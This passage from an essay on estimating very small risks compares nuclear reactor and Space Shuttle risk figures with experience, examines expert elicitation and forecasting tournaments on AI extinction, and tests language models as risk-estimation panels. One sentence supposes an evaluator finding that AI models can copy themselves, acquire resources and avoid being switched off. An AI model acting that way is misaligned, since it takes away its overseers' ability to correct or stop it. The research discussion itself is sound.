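The effect on the study's results was probably much smaller than a factor of 500. After a test at a German reactor showed that its shutdown system didn't work, NRC staff used 659 reactor-years of experience to estimate how often such systems fail. From that estimate, the reviewers calculated a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 each time a reactor needed to shut down, four to five times the study's estimate.

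The reviewers defended the study's use of elicited judgments. Engineers had estimated the probabilities of single steps in an accident, mostly from experience with similar events, and nobody had directly estimated the probability of a core melt as a whole. The reviewers compared these engineers with racing handicappers, whose odds match race results well in the long run. They worried more about steps nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

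In response, the NRC (1979) said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It still let its staff use the estimates to compare designs and rank accidents, as long as they took the criticisms into account. A contractor, Science Applications, Inc., replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had most likely overstated the average risk, by a factor of 12. But it agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty, and estimated that error at a factor of 13.

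Two months after the NRC's announcement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A fairly minor fault started the accident, a valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread what was happening. The study had named minor faults, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and the reviewers had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. So the study had done quite well at discrimination, however large the error in its total.

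### How many core melts have there been?

Comparing the prediction with experience requires a count of accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how one counts the three melted cores at Fukushima. Other authors have chosen different accidents and reactors. The NRC collected several of their estimates in a guide to risk assessment, and the table shows how much the estimates depend on these choices.

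| What the count includes | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| All power reactors, including early experimental ones | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The same, without doubtful cases | 6 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Accidents at the top of the international severity scale, with Fukushima as three | 4 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one each | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only boiling-water reactors with containments of two older types, including Fukushima's | 3 | 1 in 630 |
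| Only US water-cooled reactors | 1 | 1 in 3,800 |

All of these rates are higher than 1 in 20,000, but some are stronger evidence against that estimate than others. If the study's figure applied worldwide, the expected number of core melts in about 15,400 reactor-years would be 0.8. The chance of three or more would be about 4%, and the chance of six or more about 1 in 7,000, although the latter figure wrongly treats the three melts at Fukushima as independent. The US record is the fairest comparison because the study was about US reactors. At 1 in 20,000, there was a 17% chance of at least one melt in the 3,839 reactor-years to 2014, so a single accident is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

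*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) includes smaller nuclear accidents because severe ones are scarce. Its database has more than three times as many accidents as studies that rely on the official severity scale. The larger sample makes the statistics more stable, but an analyst must still extrapolate from minor accidents to severe ones. The paper also notes that the accident rate changes over time because the industry learns from its accidents.

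The NRC's main objection to counting is based on this last point. Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, illustrates it in *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014) with the US presidency. Four presidents were assassinated in 211 years, which gives a yearly risk of 1.9%, but nobody thinks a modern president faces the same risk as Lincoln. In statistical terms, the years are not exchangeable. Apostolakis also imagines an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The failure rate is 1 in 5 whichever mission it was, but the astronaut should worry much more if it was the last than if it was the first and engineers have since fixed the fault.

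US plants made major changes after Three Mile Island and again after Fukushima. Apostolakis therefore prefers the plants' own risk assessments, which average about 1 in 21,000 per reactor-year, to the 1 in 3,800 from the US record. He is right that old accidents can overstate the present risk. But the engineers who estimate how much a repair has lowered the risk use the same kind of model that the accident called into question. If they may discard the earlier record after every accident, experience can never show that their models are too optimistic. The NRC partly agrees. It considers worldwide accident rates too crude for regulating a particular plant, but thinks analysts should re-examine their methods if those rates differ greatly from the calculated ones.

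### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, put the engineers' estimates at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and the managers' at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

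Some statistics supported the higher estimates. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They may have confused a requirement with an estimate, and Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

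Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems.

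The managers also did not revise their estimate in response to evidence. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before a seal failure destroyed *Challenger*. The designers had intended no erosion, so each case was a sign that nobody fully understood the seals. But officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. They also took each safe return as further evidence of safety.

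NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights, a loss rate of 1 in 68. If the true probability had been 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The record is therefore very strong evidence against the managers' estimate, but it is reasonably consistent with any risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Feynman interviewed engineers after *Challenger* was lost, and the loss may have made some of them more pessimistic.

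Towards the end of the programme, NASA analysts applied their detailed risk model to the shuttle as it had been on earlier flights. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If that is right, even the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten at the start. One loss in the first 25 flights is compatible with a risk of 1 in 10, which gives a 27% chance of at most one loss. But the analysts already knew what had destroyed both shuttles, so the model's agreement with the record is not an independent test of the method.

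### Asking experts how often large pipes break

US rules require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a sudden break in its largest pipe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered relaxing this rule and wanted to know how often pipes of different sizes break. No large breaks had occurred, so the NRC asked a panel of 12 specialists to estimate the frequencies. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, published in 2008, reports their estimates.

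The panellists estimated ratios, so they didn't have to state tiny probabilities directly. A few of them first used operating records or models of crack growth to estimate how often pipes would break in well-defined base cases. Each panellist then listed the pipes and kinds of damage that mattered most, picked a suitable base case for each, and estimated how many times more or less often a break would happen there than in the base case. If the base case has a yearly frequency of 1 in a million and the ratio is 1 to 50, the result is 1 in 50 million. Panellists also gave a low and a high value for each ratio, with a 5% chance that the true ratio was below the low value and a 5% chance that it was above the high one. They answered in day-long interviews and could revise their answers after discussing the group's results.

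People can also misjudge ratios badly, as the students in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study did when they compared strokes with botulism. Using a base case that closely resembles the pipe in question should reduce this problem, because the ratio is then closer to 1. But for the largest pipes, even the base cases relied on extrapolation.

The table gives the panel's combined estimates for pressurized-water reactors, the more common type.

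| Size of hole | Low estimate (5%) | Median | High estimate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an inch | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 43 |
| 3 inches | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 14 inches | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 31 inches | 1 in 29 billion | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 12 million |

The high estimate is 33 times the low one for the smallest holes and about 2,300 times the low one for the largest. These ranges reflect the uncertainty that a typical panellist expressed. The panellists also disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the confidence bounds on some of the combined figures span up to three orders of magnitude.

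The NRC could check the panel's estimates only for the smallest breaks. For boiling-water reactors, the panel's average was 6.5 in 10,000 per year, and the operating record gave 5.5 in 10,000. For pressurized-water reactors, the panel's estimate was about twice the recorded rate. With leaks in the thin steam generator tubes excluded, which are common enough to be counted, the estimate was nearly five times the recorded rate, and the NRC attributed the gap to the panel's concern about a type of corrosion. These are good results, but many panellists had started from the same operating record, so the comparison mostly shows that they used it sensibly and provides little evidence about breaks a million times rarer.

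The NRC's results depended more on how it combined the experts' answers than on any other choice it tested. If three experts estimate one in a million, one in 100 million and one in 10 billion, the geometric mean is one in 100 million, but the ordinary average is about 34 times higher because it depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The NRC used geometric means for its main results, since these were close to the middle of the panel's opinions. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the correct overall probability. The NRC declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose, and its staff considered the alternatives when they chose a pipe size for the proposed rule.

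The NRC also corrected for overconfidence. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so it widened the ranges of panellists who had given unusually narrow ones. When it tried correcting every panellist's ranges, the average and high estimates rose so much that it considered the results unsupportable. With no correction, those estimates fell modestly. There were no known breaks in large pipes to compare the results with, so the NRC had to choose the correction partly by whether the results looked plausible. Widening a range also doesn't help much if the expert's central estimate is far off.

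The panel's figures apply to plants that follow the rules on construction and operation, and they exclude earthquakes and accidents such as a crane dropping its load on a pipe. When an estimate is as low as 1 in 830 million, an excluded cause could easily add more risk than everything the panel considered. The NRC commissioned a separate study of earthquakes.

### A volcano under Yucca Mountain

The US Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, near several small volcanoes, the youngest of which last erupted roughly 80,000 years ago. The department had to estimate the chance that molten rock would cut through the repository. In 1995 and 1996, its contractors asked ten earth scientists, who reviewed the evidence together in workshops and on field trips before giving separate assessments.

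These experts judged how many eruptions had occurred in the region, which periods and areas were relevant, and how far molten rock would spread underground. The contractors then calculated the probability from each expert's answers, so these experts didn't guess the final number either. As a simplified example, if a new volcano forms in the region every 200,000 years on average, and 1 in 300 would cut through the repository, the yearly probability is about 1 in 60 million.

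The panel's overall average was close to that, at 1.5 in 100 million per year. The 90% range ran from about 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 20 million, roughly two orders of magnitude. Most of that spread came from each expert's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between experts, since a handful of past eruptions is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

Even so, a range of two orders of magnitude was too wide to settle whether the department could ignore an eruption. Federal rules let it ignore any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million per year. The panel's average was slightly above that limit, and its range extended well above and below it, so the department had to analyse what an eruption would do to the waste. No one could observe the site for long enough to check the estimate, so the experts' work was most useful for showing which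 assumptions the estimate depended on.

### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

Both panels gave their members equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The organisers ask each expert about quantities from the expert's field, such as past measurements that the expert is unlikely to remember. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

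If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 18 of 20 true answers should fall between the low and high values. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that an accurate expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert scores about 0.62 if two true answers fall below the range, two above it and eight in each half of it, because an accurate expert would often do this badly. If five fall in each of those four places, the expert has missed half the true answers and scores about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ranges. Experts who score below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

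In a review of 33 such studies, Colson and Cooke found that roughly seven in ten of more than 300 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, low enough that statisticians would usually reject the claim that their probabilities were accurate. This is a good reason to test experts before relying on them. It also suggests that asking for a range doesn't remove the overconfidence that Slovic and colleagues found when people gave odds.

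The method is less helpful for extreme probabilities. Twenty questions can show whether the truth falls outside an expert's range much more often than 10% of the time, but they are too few to test a one-in-a-million probability. Organisers could instead ask about tiny rates, but somebody must first have counted enough events to know the answer. This is possible for botulism deaths in the United States, because the country has hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has observed close to a billion reactor-years, so the nearest available questions about pipes concern cracks and small leaks.

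An expert who does well on those questions may also be better at judging large breaks, but that is an assumption. If experts disagree by three orders of magnitude and the method gives nearly all the weight to one of them, the answers to 20 questions about ordinary leaks could change the estimate for the largest pipe a thousandfold.

### Overall guesses and component data

The managers' 1 in 100,000 is the clearest example in this section of an extreme probability for a whole system that experience could later test. It was too low by a factor of about 1,500. The engineers' overall estimates were far better, but they had thousands of rocket flights and many engine tests to draw on. One spacecraft is too little evidence to judge how accurate overall estimates usually are, but the case shows that people with access to the same organisation's data can differ by a factor of a thousand, and that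 the people in charge can be wrong.

The evidence on calculated estimates is better, particularly for the individual figures that go into them. The NRC found that the failure rates of selected components in service generally agreed with the values in risk assessments. This isn't surprising, since analysts take most of those values from operating experience. The NRC also compared calculated and observed reliability for five types of whole safety system. The two agreed reasonably well for four types, and the fifth had too little data. Some early figures for how often accidents begin came from expert judgment, and those turned out to be too high.

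For whole plants, the US record is about five times worse than the Reactor Safety Study predicted. That error is much smaller than the managers', and a single accident could be bad luck. But the comparison does not support a panel that simply announces "one in a million", because the study's analysts had data on pumps and valves and used judgment only for single steps. An AI developer who draws a fault tree but has to guess every number in it is in a weaker position.

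Accurate estimates at around 1 in 20,000 also don't guarantee that much smaller estimates are accurate, because rare shared causes of failure make up more of the total risk as designers remove the ordinary ones. The NRC lists calculated core-damage rates for new reactor designs as low as 4 in 100 million per reactor-year. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take 75 million reactor-years without an accident, about 5,000 times what the world's power reactors had accumulated by the time of Fukushima.

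## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on AI catastrophe

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have much less data than nuclear engineers, who can count pump failures even when core melts are too rare to count. But some of these forecasters have a long record of predicting other things. The best records come from tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards.

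In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Five research groups competed. After two years, one of them, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people over three years, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017). On average, the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Overconfidence was worst in the most confident forecasts. An hour of training halved the gap over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to about 1 point.

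These results are much better than those of Slovic and colleagues' participants, who gave odds of a million to one and were often wrong. They show that people can be well calibrated about one-off political events. But a gap of 1 percentage point, which hardly matters to a forecast of 70%, is ten thousand times as large as a probability of one in a million. The half-million forecasts also cover only 344 questions. If a forecaster had called one outcome almost impossible on every question and had always been right, the rule of three would still only support an upper limit of about 1 in 115 on how often such outcomes happen.

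The project's data also show that precise numbers are worth having. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts to match the vaguer language of intelligence analysts, such as three levels of confidence or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on forecasts near 0% or 100%, so the precision of less extreme forecasts was informative too. However, the finest scale they describe uses whole percentages from 0 to 100, so one in a million rounds to zero.

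Most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%, according to the economist Ezra Karger in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Karger helped run the tournament whose questions fell furthest outside that range.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

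From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on one of the threats. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, so it ran the tournament in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw what the others had concluded. At every stage participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them, and the institute paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

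It is hard to reward accuracy in forecasts about 2100, particularly forecasts of human extinction. For short-run questions, the tournament's organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule. For long-run risks, they asked participants for their own probability and for a prediction of what superforecasters and experts would say. They rewarded only the prediction, although the tournament's best-known figures are participants' own probabilities. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid for matching superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid for matching the truth, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But that experiment used questions that were soon resolved. If superforecasters share a mistake about AI, a participant earns more by predicting the mistake than by correcting it.

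Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts differed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, so the middle half of their answers spanned a 48-fold range. A quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the institute's graph. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

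The samples also weren't random. Only 29 AI experts answered the question, and all the experts had volunteered for a four-month project. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, which would lower the experts' median. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, which would raise the superforecasters' median.

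### Four months of argument

The two groups' forecasts moved slightly closer. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell less, from 12 to 8, because the superforecasters' median also fell. Even this movement may not be due to persuasion. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final figures partly depend on who stayed.

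Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this is harder to explain if participants were weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule than if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Some participants instead blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments, often with strangers who took days to reply. One wished for calls to explore the disagreements in more depth.

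The institute tried again with 22 people who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger thought the groups understood each other's arguments well by the end, but they barely converged. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups together. The best one they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only about 1 point.

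One of these events shows why the expected change is so small. The sceptics saw a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator would find leading AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If that happened, they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, consistency would require them to lower the estimate only slightly:

(0.1% − 1% × 1%) ÷ 99% ≈ 0.09%

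The sceptics were willing to revise their low figure in response to evidence. They named a finding that would multiply it by ten, but they didn't expect to see it. The two groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of disasters within 1,000 years, including the loss of half the world's population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was apparently about timing.

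### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses four AI questions, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. Three of the questions are about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

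| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If each group is treated as a single forecaster and the questions as independent, dividing the product of the experts' four probabilities by the product of the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But language models improved surprisingly fast, and this probably explains most of the results. If it explains all of them, the four questions provide only about as much evidence as one, a ratio of about 3.

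Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than the educated members of the public who took part, but the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, on which a forecast of no change scores well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it was no better than extending the trend.

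The follow-up also tested whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a forecaster's short-run record gives no guidance on whether to believe their estimate for 2100. A strong correlation would have been some reason to prefer one side, although accuracy on 38 questions about things like hydrogen prices would still be weak evidence about extinction.

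The tournament's superforecasters expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and its experts expected about $65 million. In Rodriguez and Harris's 2024 interview, Karger said he expected both figures to prove too low, with the superforecasters further off. But he saw little link between experts' cost forecasts and how worried they were about AI.

Even so, forecasters who expected slow progress might reasonably raise their risk estimates when progress turns out to be fast, and a survey from May and June 2026 suggests by how much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress over the same period.

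| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

A fivefold change is substantial, but only about a tenth of the 48-fold range between the quartiles of AI experts' estimates in 2022. If the new experts disagree as widely, telling them all how fast AI will progress would not resolve most of their disagreement. The groups' attitudes to risk are also more complicated than the tournament suggested. When the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, superforecasters gave a higher median probability than experts, 70% compared with 62%.

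### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI because forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a trustworthy theory to base them on. Even the collapse of the Soviet Union can be compared with other political upheavals. For AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

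Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by comparing its computing power with the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this calculation weak, and it doesn't address loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the explanations that tournament participants gave, and found speculation rather than quantitative models. For example, one participant suggested that AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster, and another that it might leave Earth alone and look for resources in space.

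The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record, but forecasts of rare events are hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The events have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a 95% chance of the better forecaster coming out ahead would require on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. These numbers are so large mostly because giving the forecasters different questions adds noise. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, so it would be an overstatement to call the error undetectable. But that is about 300 times the number of questions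 in Moore and colleagues' data.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who find AI frightening are more likely to study its risks. Unsure forecasters also have a reason to stay well above zero, since under the logarithmic score they receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in public policy because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. They accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a record on those.

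Karger argues that governments can't avoid forecasts by refusing to write them down. A legislator deciding whether to hold a hearing on extinction from AI is already judging whether the risk is large enough to matter. Published figures at least let people say whether they think the risk is higher or lower, and why. Karger hopes to track beliefs about catastrophes the way central banks have tracked economists' expectations of inflation for decades. He also suggests making any important calculation twice, once with the superforecasters' figure and once with the experts'. If the better policy at 0.3% is different from the better policy at 3%, the policymaker knows that the choice depends on a number nobody can settle.

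In an interview, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower, and they take the interview as a sign that such numbers mean little to the people who use them. Karger thinks it shows that very smart people can be badly calibrated about unlikely events. But the 15% figure did reveal how much Khan differed from other optimists, which the word "optimist" alone would have hidden.

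Karger is right that a stated number is more useful than an unstated one. Friedman and colleagues' results support this for ordinary political forecasts. It also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy views, because they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgment about the same unmeasured probability. But this doesn't make 0.38% or 3% accurate. A government can use the two figures to find out where people disagree, but it has no good reason to enter either one in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate.

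### From a few percent to one in a million

Most of these figures are percentages or tenths of a percent, thousands of times larger than one in a million. If experienced forecasters differ by a factor of eight about a risk of around 1%, they are unlikely to be more reliable about much smaller risks, on which they get even less feedback. But the factor of eight measures how much they disagreed on that one question, not how wrong they were.

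Participants in the tournament estimated the probability of extinction from AI by three dates. A fall in the world's population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. One median estimate was exactly one in a million.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

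The groups were furthest apart where the probabilities were smallest. This may be because people find small probabilities hard to judge, but these forecasts were also for nearer dates, so they depended more on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Small probabilities don't always cause disagreement, since both groups gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger thinks they agreed because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Both groups may also have read the same published estimates.

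Researchers can test how well people estimate small probabilities when the true frequency is known. In their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but the institute has begun larger experiments of this kind. They could show which way of asking works best for stings and lightning, but applying the result to AI would require assuming that the same method works as well for a risk with no base rate. The experts and superforecasters gave their estimates as percentages, and a "1 in X" format might have lowered them, as it did the public's.

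The question about extinction by 2030 will resolve soon, but the answer will probably provide little evidence about which group forecast better. Superforecasters put the probability at one in a million and experts at 1 in 5,000, so if humanity survives, the result will favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002.

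## Tests of language models as estimators of risk

Good forecasters are scarce and slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. A detailed risk model can need thousands of separate estimates, which a language model can supply in minutes. If its answers were as good as an expert panel's, a company could get estimates for every branch of a fault tree and update them whenever the evidence changed.

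The procedure imitates structured elicitation among people. Researchers write a briefing and send it to several copies of one model, each with a different persona. In Lorenz and Fritz's cybersecurity panels, the five personas include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons without seeing the other answers. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them. The original copies then revise their answers, and the researchers take the mean or median.

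### Predicting success rates that somebody has measured

Most quantities in a risk model have no known true value, so Lorenz and Fritz began with some that do. They used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Cybench gives results for 20 agents on 40 hacking puzzles, and CyberGym for 23 agents on 1,507 software vulnerabilities. BountyBench covers 10 agents and three kinds of task: finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. They hid one success rate, showed the panel of five personas all the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number. For this test, the personas answered only once, without feedback.

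The estimates of the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the visible results. Two of three open-weight models were about as accurate. The models were probably not just remembering published results, because the errors rose to 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1 when Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without showing any others.

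The plausible ranges were less reliable. They contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals.

The researchers also tested whether the estimates depended on evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark and left only the numbers, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the visible scores produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. With all the information restored, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.92. On BountyBench, the correlation within each kind of task rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

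Nearly all of the improvement came from the agents' names. One panellist, for example, placed an agent between a stronger and a weaker one whose scores were available to it. This is a sensible use of evidence, but it requires similar cases with known rates, which a panel estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe does not have.

### Model panels and human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, which Malcolm Murray's team published in March 2025, experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 percentage points of one human panel on average, and the Opus 4.1 panel within 13. But the study's two human panels differed by 17 points, so matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

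The models diverged more when they had to extrapolate. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, both models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

The organisers of the remaining study, on ransomware, had already compared experts with a language model themselves. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each part of an attack on a smaller business. They did the study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in a single round, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates. The prompt, which Murray and colleagues give in their methodology paper,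 also told the model to criticise its own answer, for example by calculating the ratio of its estimate to the success rate without AI.

On probabilities, the model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. Such gaps add up quickly, because the risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. If the three quantities are each 54% lower, the total falls tenfold:

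0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.1

The experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in fact sometimes more than ten times the model's.

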